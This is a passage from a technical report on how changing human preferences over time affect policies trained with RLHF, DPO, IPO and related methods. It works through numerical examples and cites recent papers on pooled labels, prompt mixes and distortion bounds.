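Pooling labels can even produce majority preferences that no single ranking fits. Tang and colleagues note that maximizing a reward implicitly assumes that all responses can be put in a single order. Suppose people rank three responses A, B, C one year, B, C, A the next and C, A, B the year after. If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from the three years, two thirds favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A, so no reward function can reproduce those majorities.

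### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to avoid the Bradley–Terry model. They replace the reward with the average probability that people prefer a response to an alternative drawn from the dataset's distribution μ:

g(y) = E_{y′∼μ} [P(y preferred to y′)].

As Shirali and colleagues point out, this is the Borda count. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO in the same form, but draws the alternatives from the reference policy. The optimum has the familiar shape, proportional to π_ref exp(g/β), and the training loss is again a function of the gap in log-ratios:

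L(θ) = E [(log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))²].

IPO pulls the gap towards a finite target, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. If all labellers prefer A to B, the reference policy and μ are uniform and β = 1, the optimal IPO policy produces A 62.2% of the time, while under DPO that share approaches 100%. IPO also gives near-unanimous comparisons less weight than DPO does. In another simulation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, one of four responses won 99% of its comparisons against one rival but lost most of those against the other two. At β = 0.1, DPO favoured that response, while IPO favoured one that beat each of the others 75% of the time.

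The IPO optimum still moves when preferences do. For the running example, with alternatives drawn equally from A and B, it is as follows.

| β | A under the old preferences | A under the new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 9.0% |

The change at β = 1 is much smaller than with DPO, mostly because the Borda count lies between 0 and 1, which means the same β holds the policy closer to the reference. But at β = 0.1, an IPO policy trained on the old labels is also badly wrong for current users.

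IPO therefore drops the Bradley–Terry reward but still assumes fixed preferences. The probability P in its objective is an average over people and does not depend on time. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO optimum as a function of the matrix of preference probabilities, the distribution that supplies the compared responses, and the reference policy. If the matrix changes over time, each date has its own optimum, but a single trained policy must again be used for all dates.

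IPO's derivation remains valid for pooled labels in a narrow sense. A blend of old and new preference probabilities is also a possible set of preference probabilities, and IPO finds the optimum for that blend. In the example, 62.5% of people in an equal blend prefer A, so IPO would favour A even though most current users prefer B.

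## Checking whether the prompt distribution matters

Users change what they ask as well as what they like. Because the KL-regularized objective averages over prompts, a new mix of prompts can make an old policy suboptimal for a real network, even if nobody's preferences have changed. This doesn't happen if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses.

### Why the prompt distribution drops out

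Let f(x) be the frequency of prompt x, and J_x the KL-regularized objective for that prompt alone. The full objective is

Σ_x f(x) J_x(π(· | x)).

An unrestricted policy can have its probabilities set separately for each prompt, so maximizing the sum means maximizing every J_x. Multiplying J_x by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximizes it, so the best policy for a prompt is the same whether that prompt makes up 80% of the data or 2%. Shirali and colleagues note that the average over prompts matters in practice but does not affect the optimal policy in theory. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same separation to a wider class of objectives, in which another measure of how well the policy answers a prompt can replace the average reward.

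The DPO loss is also a sum over prompts. With enough labels, an unrestricted policy fits the preferences for each prompt whatever the mix, but the mix affects how precisely the reward gaps are estimated when labels are few. If the true reward gap is 2 for each of two prompts and a developer splits 1,000 labels 80/20 between them, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.11 for the common prompt and 0.22 for the rarer one.

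The argument holds only if f(x) is positive for every prompt x. If f(x) is zero, J_x drops out of the sum, and the objective does not favour any policy for that prompt over another.

### Two prompts that share a parameter

Suppose the running example now has two prompts, each with the same long, careful answer A and short, direct answer B. The first is a question about whether two medicines are safe together, for which A's reward is higher by 2, so 88.1% of people prefer A. The second is a question about when a pharmacy closes, for which B's reward is higher by 2, so 11.9% prefer A. These preferences never change. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1, as before.

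Suppose a single parameter sets the model's log-odds of A for both prompts. RLHF with a correct reward model then sets those log-odds to the average reward gap, which is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 if 80% of prompts are about medicines. DPO instead matches the overall share of labels for A.

| Medicine / pharmacy prompts | Separate parameters | Shared parameter, RLHF | Shared parameter, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
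| 80/20 | A 88.1% and 11.9% | A 76.9% on both | A 72.8% on both |
| 20/80 | A 88.1% and 11.9% | A 23.1% on both | A 27.2% on both |

The prompt mix determines which answer the model usually gives when prompts share a parameter, but has no effect when they have separate ones. If the developer trains with DPO on the 80/20 mix and users then switch to 20/80, the policy's average shortfall from the unrestricted optimum rises from 0.27 to 0.82. Someone watching only user satisfaction could easily mistake this for preference drift.

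Sharing also means that real drift on some prompts can change the model's answers on prompts where opinion is stable. If users in the 80/20 case begin to want long answers about pharmacies too, the best shared log-odds under RLHF rise from 1.2 to 2. The model should then answer questions about medicines with A more often, even though users' preferences about those answers have not changed.

When only the mix of prompts has changed, two-stage RLHF is easy to correct. If the reward model has learned both gaps, the developer can rerun the reinforcement learning stage on current prompts without buying new labels. With DPO, the developer can reweight the existing labels by prompt.

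### Interference in language models

A language model uses nearly all of its parameters for every prompt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a model cannot represent the KL-regularized optimum, the best policy it can represent may look very different from that optimum.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to measure the conflict between prompts. A prompt's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the model's success on that prompt fastest. If two prompts' gradients have a negative inner product, a small step along one gradient lowers the model's success on the other prompt. In the paper's toy model, two prompts with nearly identical representations but opposite correct answers have almost exactly opposite gradients.

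One of their additional experiments changes almost nothing except the weights of the prompts. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems to maximize pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct. On any single problem, this pushes the model in the same direction as maximizing success on one attempt. But a problem that the model solves with probability p gets the weight 8(1 − p)⁷, so one with a 10% success rate counts almost 5 million times as much as one with a 90% success rate. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points after 500 training steps, while success on a single attempt fell by 2.4 points. The correct answers were the same throughout, so only the weighting can explain the conflict. The size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

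*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports similar interference when models train on checked answers, and finds that it correlates strongly with falling pass@k on four benchmarks. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Briefly training it on mathematics again at the end raised its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. They also found that training on one domain can damage performance on another even when the gradients for the two domains as a whole are nearly orthogonal, so a lack of conflict between these gradients does not rule out interference.

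### What DPO fits when the true reward is out of reach

The gap between 72.8% and 76.9% in the table is an instance of a general result. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study policies with fewer parameters than there are prompt–response pairs, which includes every real language model. Let R be the set of implicit rewards that such a policy can express, r* the true reward, and n(x, y, y′) the number of times labellers compare y with y′ on prompt x. With unlimited labels in these proportions, DPO finds the reward r in R that minimizes

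Σ n(x, y, y′) d(σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

where d is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto R. If R contains the true reward, up to a constant per prompt, the minimum is zero and the counts do not matter. If it doesn't, statisticians call the model misspecified, and the counts decide which errors DPO tolerates. A prompt's frequency enters through these counts, as does the choice of responses to compare, which the next section takes up.

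Gopalan and colleagues show how bad the result can be with an example of one prompt and three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy's probabilities for these responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0. Changing θ can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit the preference for the first, which lowers the probability of the second, the best response.

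| Comparisons (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 1 with 3) | Method | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO reverses the order of the first two responses and gets a lower average reward than the reference policy. The calculation assumes a perfect fit to the exact preference probabilities, so a shortage of labels or poor optimization can't explain the result. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot get a lower average reward than the reference policy, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and has no KL penalty.

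AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. It allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, leave the RLHF solution unchanged. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so that part no longer distorts θ.

In the pharmacy example with the 80/20 mix, offsets may change the two reward gaps only if the changes average to zero over the prompts. Adding 0.8 to the medicine gap and −3.2 to the pharmacy gap satisfies this rule. Together with shared log-odds of 1.2, these offsets reproduce the true gaps of 2 and −2. AuxDPO therefore gives A 76.9% of the time, just as RLHF does. With the 20/80 mix, both give A 23.1% of the time. AuxDPO removes the distortion that DPO adds, but like RLHF, it still depends on the prompt distribution.

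The theory behind AuxDPO also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference. The figures in the three-response example match β = 1, where AuxDPO sets θ to −0.5. Maximizing the KL-regularized objective exactly gives θ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as the exact solution.

### Rare prompts

A shared model answers prompts that are rare or missing in its training data by generalizing from other prompts. If pharmacy questions make up 1% of the labels in the example, DPO gives the long answer to them 87.3% of the time, although 88.1% of people want the short one. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not help. If opinion on a rare prompt reverses, even fresh labels will barely change the policy unless the developer collects more of them for that prompt or gives them more weight.

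Gopalan and colleagues found a comparable pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. DPO raised overall accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1% but lowered it in five of the ten subjects they list, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, overall accuracy with DPO reached 46.6%, and all ten subjects improved. The two training sets differ in more than coverage, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

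AuxDPO trained on UltraFeedback reached 39.3% and improved on every listed subject. However, it reserved 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs in the setup, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

### Conversations

In a conversation, the prompt for the second reply contains the first reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the whole transcript up to the user's latest message as the prompt. How often each transcript occurs depends on the policy, even if the reward function is fixed and users never change their minds.

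This alters the optimum itself. The policy's first reply affects which prompts come next, and some prompts offer a better attainable score than others. If each reply earns its own reward, the best first reply follows

π*(y₁ | x₁) ∝ π_ref(y₁ | x₁) exp([r(x₁, y₁) + V(x₁, y₁)]/β),

where V is the average of β log Z(x₂) over the messages x₂ that the user might send next, with each x₂ including the transcript so far. The partition function does not cancel here, because the two replies lead to different prompts. Suppose A's reward is higher by 1 on the first turn, but A tends to confuse users and lowers the best attainable score on the next turn by 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 26.9% of the time instead of 73.1%. If preferences about the second reply drift, the best first reply can change too.

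An unrestricted policy still has a single best next reply for each transcript, however often that transcript occurs. But training has to cover the transcripts that the new policy will produce, so good performance on transcripts written by an older model is not enough. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) proves an improvement guarantee for multi-turn policies, with gains averaged over the states that the improved policy visits.

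Gao and colleagues tested this with a fixed reward model and Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. They trained Llama 3 8B in several ways, then had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's five-turn conversations with the original model's.

| Method | Earlier turns come from | Responses to compare come from | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last turn | Dataset | Dataset | 45.8% |
| DPO on the last turn | Dataset | Current policy | 51.6% |
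| DPO on the last turn | Current policy | Current policy | 53.7% |
| REFUEL, on all turns | Current policy | Current policy | 56.6% |

REFUEL, the paper's own method, picks a turn at random, samples two replies there, continues both conversations to the end, and trains the policy on the difference in final reward. DPO trained entirely on old transcripts did worse than the original model. Most of its recovery came from fresh responses, and fresh earlier turns added only about 2 points. That gain is small for a test on 500 prompts, but the same comparison for the two other algorithms showed gains of 2.7 and 3.7 points.

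Generating fresh transcripts takes a lot of compute. *DRIFT* (2026), whose name does not refer to preference drift, notes that standard online training must do this at every update, so the compute required grows with the length of the conversations.

### Training for the worst mix of prompts

A developer who cannot predict the future prompt mix can train for an unfavorable one. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) minimize the loss on the worst distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the training data. This distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, so the 80/20 and 20/80 mixes are 0.6 apart. In each small batch, the algorithm moves a share ρ of the weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the example with the highest. In a batch of 16 with ρ =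 0.2, that example's weight rises from 6% to 26%.

If the weight can move only between prompts, robust DPO with ρ = 0.2 trains the shared policy in the pharmacy example for a 60/40 mix. The policy then gives A 57.6% of the time instead of 72.8%. Its average shortfall rises from 0.27 to 0.35 if the mix stays at 80/20, but falls from 0.82 to 0.54 if the mix switches to 20/80. With separate parameters and enough labels, this kind of robustness would change nothing.

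Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The scores below are percentages.

| Model and test | Standard | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward model, RewardBench | 72.3 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral reward model, RewardBench | 79.3 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma DPO, HHH Alignment | 69.2 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
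| Gemma DPO, MT-Bench | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| Mistral DPO, HHH Alignment | 75.5 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 70.8 |
| Mistral DPO, MT-Bench | 67.7 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 73.2 |

The reward models improved little or not at all on average, and a large ρ made them much worse. DPO benefited more, especially on Mistral. But robust DPO also did better on held-out data from the training distribution, where Gemma's score rose from 60.9 to 62.2 at ρ = 0.4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from focusing on hard examples rather than from preparing for a different mix of prompts.

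The method also has a robust version of the reinforcement learning stage, which gives more weight to prompts where the policy scores low. However, preference comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an arbitrary constant, and that constant can change which prompt counts as the worst. Robust DPO avoids this problem because its loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

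Mandal and colleagues mention preference drift as one reason to want robustness, but their test sets differ from the training data in content and source, and any difference in date is not deliberate. For reward models and DPO, their worst case ranges over labelled comparisons, so in principle it can include changed preferences as well as changed prompts. But ρ would have to be 0.71 to cover the reversal in the original running example, where the share preferring A falls from 98.2% to 26.9%. Both reward models had already lost about 10 points at ρ = 0.4.

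## Working out what mixed old and new labels train a policy toward

When there are only two possible responses, training on old and new comparisons together produces a compromise between the old and new preferences, but this compromise is not the optimum for the average of the two rewards. With three or more responses, even their order can depend on which comparisons the dataset contains.

### The pooled preference probability

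Let q(t) be the share of labels that people gave at time t. If the dataset has no dates, the probability that a label prefers y₁ to y₂ is a weighted average of logistic functions:

p̄(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Σ_t q(t) σ(r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂)).

Shirali and colleagues take this average over types of user. This report takes it over labelling times instead, which assumes that the time of a label is independent of which pair the labeller saw. The assumption can easily fail, since new labels often compare responses from newer models. When it fails, each pair has its own mix of dates and needs its own q(t).

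DPO would find the optimal policy for the average reward, r̄ = Σ_t q(t) r_t, if labellers preferred y₁ with probability σ(r̄(x, y₁) − r̄(x, y₂)). That probability differs from p̄ because the logistic function flattens out as the reward gap grows. Increasing a reward gap from 4 to 8 adds as much to the average gap as increasing it from 0 to 4, but raises the probability of the preferred response by less than 2 percentage points instead of 48. Labels therefore provide little information about the size of large reward gaps.

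If preferences change only a little, the difference hardly matters. When the gap falls from 2 to 1 halfway through data collection, 80.6% of pooled labels favour the better response, and the average reward implies 81.8%. Shirali and colleagues approximate the difference with a correction proportional to the variance of the gap:

p̄ ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × variance, where m is the average gap.

This correction gives the right figure here, 80.6%. In the running example, with equal numbers of old and new labels, it gives 52.2% instead of the true 62.5%, so it is unreliable for a large reversal.

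The same kind of average appears in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), with the labeller's state of mind in place of the date. They suggest that stressful working conditions may change what labellers reward, though they have not yet tested this on preference data. Collecting more labels averages out independent fluctuations around a stable preference, as it does label noise, but a lasting shift in one direction stays in the average, as preference drift does.

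### Two responses

For a single pair, let h be the gap in implicit reward between A and B. With many labels, DPO minimizes

−p̄ log σ(h) − (1 − p̄) log σ(−h),

and the derivative is zero when σ(h) = p̄. DPO therefore learns the log-odds of the pooled share. With half the labels old, that share is 0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.625 and h is 0.51, a gap that people held at neither date. Since β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the trained policy gives A 62.5% of the time.

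| Share of old labels | A under DPO | A under the optimum for the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 70% | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 81.8% |
| 30% | 48.3% | 62.2% |
| 20% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

With 30% old labels, the pooled labels favour B, but the average reward favours A. This happens when the share of old labels is between 20% and about 32%. Below 20% both favour B, and above 32% both favour A.

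In this example, DPO comes closer to current preferences than the average reward does, but only because the old preference was stronger and the labels reflect little of its strength. Suppose instead that the gap was −1 when labelling began and is 4 now. Training on an equal mix of old and new labels again produces A 62.5% of the time. The best policy for current users would produce A 98.2% of the time, and optimizing the average reward would come closer to that, at 81.8%.

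A small β exaggerates the majority preference in the pooled labels. At β = 0.1, the policy gives A 99.4% of the time when trained on the equal mix and 33.5% of the time when trained on the mix with 30% old labels. The optimal policy for current users gives A 0.005% of the time.

A developer would learn little about the cause from the training loss. On the equal mix, the loss cannot fall below 0.66, barely less than the 0.69 of random guessing, so the developer might conclude that labellers had no clear opinion. A model that took the date as an input could reach a loss of 0.34.

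### Why one reward cannot fit three responses

Some reward gap always reproduces the pooled share when there are two responses, but with three there may be no set of rewards that reproduces all the shares. If we add a medium-length response C to the example, with a reward always 1 higher than B's, the old rewards of A, B and C are 4, 0 and 1, and the new ones are −1, 0 and 1.

| | Old labels | New labels | Equal mix |
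|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 98.2% | 26.9% | 62.5% |
| C preferred to B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A preferred to C | 95.3% | 11.9% | 53.6% |

Under a Bradley–Terry model, the first row of the equal mix implies that A's reward is 0.51 above B's, and the second implies that C's is 1 above B's. A's reward would then be 0.49 below C's, so A would win only 38% of comparisons with C, but it wins 53.6%. No Bradley–Terry model can therefore produce these percentages, even though the majorities rank A first, C second and B third without a cycle.

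Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this check into an exact test. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero because each is a difference of two rewards. Preferences fit the model if and only if this holds for every three responses. For the equal mix, the sum is −0.63. Wills and colleagues average the square of such sums over randomly drawn triples and use the result to bound how far the best possible DPO loss exceeds that of an unrestricted predictor. Using a larger network to represent scores more accurately cannot remove this excess.

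A mild change causes a much smaller mismatch. To prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be one itself, Shirali and colleagues combine two types with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The log-odds in their example sum to within 0.03 of zero. Even a sum of exactly zero doesn't rule out drift, because labels that all come from one outdated period also give zero.

### Ranking by Borda count

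When no reward fits, DPO still settles on one. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution μ, and let s(y) be the implicit reward of response y. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every y,

E_{y′∼μ} [σ(s(y) − s(y′))] = E_{y′∼μ} [p̄(y preferred to y′)].

The right side is the Borda count of y, which IPO maximizes. The left side rises with s(y), so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher implicit reward. This result also applies to two-stage RLHF. Shirali and colleagues adapt it from work on reward models by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

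If all labels come from one reward, the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as that reward for any μ. With mixed labels, the ranking can change with μ. In the example, A does better than C in direct comparison, but C does better than A against B. C therefore has the higher Borda count if B makes up more than about 25% of the sampled responses, and otherwise A does.

| Policy, with β = 1 and a uniform reference | A | B | C |
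|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for the average reward | 54.7% | 12.2% | 33.1% |
| DPO, all three sampled equally | 39.5% | 19.2% | 41.4% |
| DPO, B is 10% of sampled responses | 42.2% | 19.2% | 38.6% |
| Optimum for the deployment reward | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |

The two DPO rows assume unlimited labels and a policy that can assign any probabilities, so they would still differ with more data or a larger model. The weighted fit that Gopalan and colleagues describe explains the difference. Sampling B less often makes the two pairs that include B rarer, so they get less weight in the fit.

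Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in sampling reverses DPO's ranking of two responses. Half the labellers assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the first two responses appear equally often, raising the third's share of the samples from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first response above the second. Noisier labellers can also change DPO's ranking without changing the order of the average rewards. With all three responses sampled equally, DPO ranks the first above the second, but halving every reward gap inside the logistic function reverses that order.

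In another of their examples, a third of labellers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but pooling the labels favors them because they narrowly have the highest Borda count. The same could happen if labellers' preferences shifted from long summaries to short ones while a developer was collecting labels.

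In another example, 90% of labellers prefer one response by a reward margin of 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it a reward 10.5 lower than the alternative's. The response has the lower average reward, but 56% of labels favour it. If the newest labels come from the 10%, DPO trains the policy to favour a response that current users strongly reject.

### How often the ranking changes in surveys

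Shirali and colleagues also looked for such cases in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They split respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and estimated each group's rewards from how often it chose each answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. When all answers were sampled equally, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. A change of 0.2 in the sampling distribution, measured by total-variation distance, changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

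Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, a change of less than 0.23 in total-variation distance was enough. However, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking for most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The groups differ by party, not by date, so these figures don't measure how often drift would change a ranking. They do suggest that the problem is modest when the preferences in the pool are similar.

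### How much average utility the methods can lose

A wrong ranking does little harm if the responses are nearly equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore measure the loss in utility. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and set the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ at σ(k(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The constant k, which they call β but which is unrelated to the KL penalty, is the largest reward gap a person can have. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the achievable average utility.

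The bounds below hold for unlimited labels, and the approximations are for large k.

| Method | Policy free to move | Policy limited to a KL distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about k and k²/4 | At least exponential in k |

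Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that labellers would prefer at least half the time over any other permitted policy, without fitting a reward. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. The exact bound for Nash learning is then 2.34, and the upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit is about 5.5.

The exponential figure comes from a population with three responses, in which almost every comparison includes one response that the reference policy almost never gives. The KL limit keeps the trained policy from giving that response often, so most of its probability must go to the other two. Labellers have rarely compared those two, and the fitted reward ranks them in the wrong order. Labels collected on an older model could create a similar mismatch if most of them concern responses that the current reference policy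 rarely gives.

The distortion of RLHF has no upper bound when the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is closer to how many developers collect labels. These results describe worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

If we replace people with dates, the bounds apply to the loss in average utility over the labelling period. They give no guarantee under r_T, because a response that was good on average may be bad now. The next section calculates the loss under r_T.

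### Why undated labels hide the average reward

A better algorithm could not recover the average reward from the same pool, because very different histories produce identical labels. In each row below, 62.5% of labels favour A.

| History of the gap between A and B | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 0.51 throughout | 0.51 |
| 4 for half the labels, −1 for the other half | 1.5 |
| 0.82 for 90% of the labels, −10 for the other 10% | −0.26 |

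The average reward favours A in the first two histories and B in the third, but the labels look the same in all three. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of choice. One of their proofs multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ and adds indifferent people until only one person in γ has a preference. This leaves the average reward unchanged, but the labels for every pair approach 50/50 as γ grows.

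Extra information about the labellers can help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for richer feedback than a choice between two responses when groups differ in ways the developer can't observe. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much preferences vary, which makes their variance correction possible.

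If every type of user labels every pair, a developer can recover the average reward exactly by training only on pairs where all types agree. Suppose each pair in the running example gets one old and one new label. Both labels favour A 26.4% of the time and B 1.3% of the time, so the odds are 20 to 1 and the log-odds are 3. Dividing by two, the number of labels per pair, gives the average reward gap of 1.5. But this method discards the 72% of pairs where the labels disagree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss that finds the right policy has to discard disagreements.

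In a test on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, ordinary DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7%. For a separate reward model, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

### What response times add

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average without knowing who gave each label. They use how long each labeller took to choose, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference.

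Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for one response over the other builds up with random fluctuations, at an average speed v equal to the difference in utility. This speed is called the drift, and it is unrelated to changes in preferences. The person chooses when the total reaches a boundary, b for the first response or −b for the second. The probability of choosing the first is σ(2bv), so without the response times this is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv.

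Decision times can distinguish between histories that produce the same choices. With b = 1, a decision takes tanh(v)/v units of time on average, which is 0.48 for the old gap of 4 and 0.92 for the new gap of −1. An equal mix of the two averages 0.70, while a constant gap of 0.51 would produce the same choices but average 0.98.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. They add the weight when the labeller chose the first response, subtract it otherwise, and divide the total by the number of labels. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average difference in utility between the two responses, whatever mix of preferences produced the labels. The weight depends on b, which they estimate from how rare very fast decisions are. With unlimited data, a method that picks the response with the highest estimated average has a distortion of 1, the lowest possible.

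In simulations, the error of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling as data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. Another test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a small payment now and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimated and target preferences was about 0.998 for the new method, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry fit. The gain was small because the Bradley–Terry fit was already close to the target.

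This is difficult to apply to language models because standard preference datasets do not record response times, and long responses take longer to read whatever the labeller thinks of them. The method also assumes that all labellers have the same boundary. If some are more cautious than others, the estimate of b approaches the least cautious labeller's boundary, which biases the result. Caution may also change over time, so labels from several years could break the assumption even if the labellers stayed the same. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, and a developer with dated labels could treat each period as a group.

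Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also use response times to help a model infer a new person's reward from a few examples. They mention that even one person's preferences may shift with experience. They prove that yes-or-no choices are not enough, but only for a transformer with a single linear attention layer. For one person with a fixed reward, ordinary logistic regression can recover the reward from enough varied choices, so the limit they prove comes from the model rather than the labels.

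### How drift differs from disagreement

The mathematics is the same whether labels differ because of who gave them or when, but a developer has different options in the two cases. When labels differ by date, the average may be the wrong goal. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a consistent ranking, because each type's reward is known only up to a constant. They weight every person equally, since unequal weights would need a strong justification. For dates, there is such a justification, because some labels record outdated preferences. Putting all the weight on the deployment date gives r_T, which is also a weighted sum and so meets their condition. An average over dates makes more sense if preferences fluctuate with the seasons or the news, because last month's labels may then predict next year's preferences worse than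 several years of labels would.

Second, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, RLHF datasets often include timestamps but identify labellers less reliably. In the running example, splitting the labels by date recovers both gaps, 4 and −1, and the developer can then use the second. If people also disagree with each other at each date, the split removes only the part of the problem caused by change over time, and the reward fitted to each period's labels still ranks responses by Borda count.

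Splitting also leaves fewer labels for estimating the most recent reward, r_T. With 100 new labels on the pair A and B, the standard error of the new gap is about 0.23, which is small enough for the developer to detect the reversal. A real dataset may have only one label per pair, so the developer has to estimate r_T from similar prompts or from older labels. The older labels can still help if they get less weight in the loss.

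## Measuring drift and the cost of an outdated policy

If we know how the reward has changed, the shortfall identity gives exactly how much we lose by keeping an old policy. Detecting a change is harder, because people often answer the same question differently even when their preferences are stable.

### The price of an old optimum

The identity holds for any fixed reward, including the deployment reward r_T. Let π_old be the optimum for the reward behind the labels and π_new the optimum for r_T, with the same reference policy and β. For one prompt, deploying π_old costs

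β D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new),

and the total cost is the average of this over the prompts that users send. Prompts on which preferences have not changed add nothing. If preferences have changed on 5% of prompts, at a cost of 1 each, the total is 0.05.

In the running example, A's reward falls from 4 to −1 while B's stays at 0. The policies from earlier sections compare as follows under the deployment reward.

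| Policy | A | Average reward | KL charge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for r_T | 26.9% | −0.269 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 50% | −0.500 | 0 | 0.120 |
| DPO, half the labels old | 62.5% | −0.625 | 0.032 | 0.277 |
| Optimum for the average reward | 81.8% | −0.818 | 0.218 | 0.656 |
| Old optimum | 98.2% | −0.982 | 0.603 | 1.205 |

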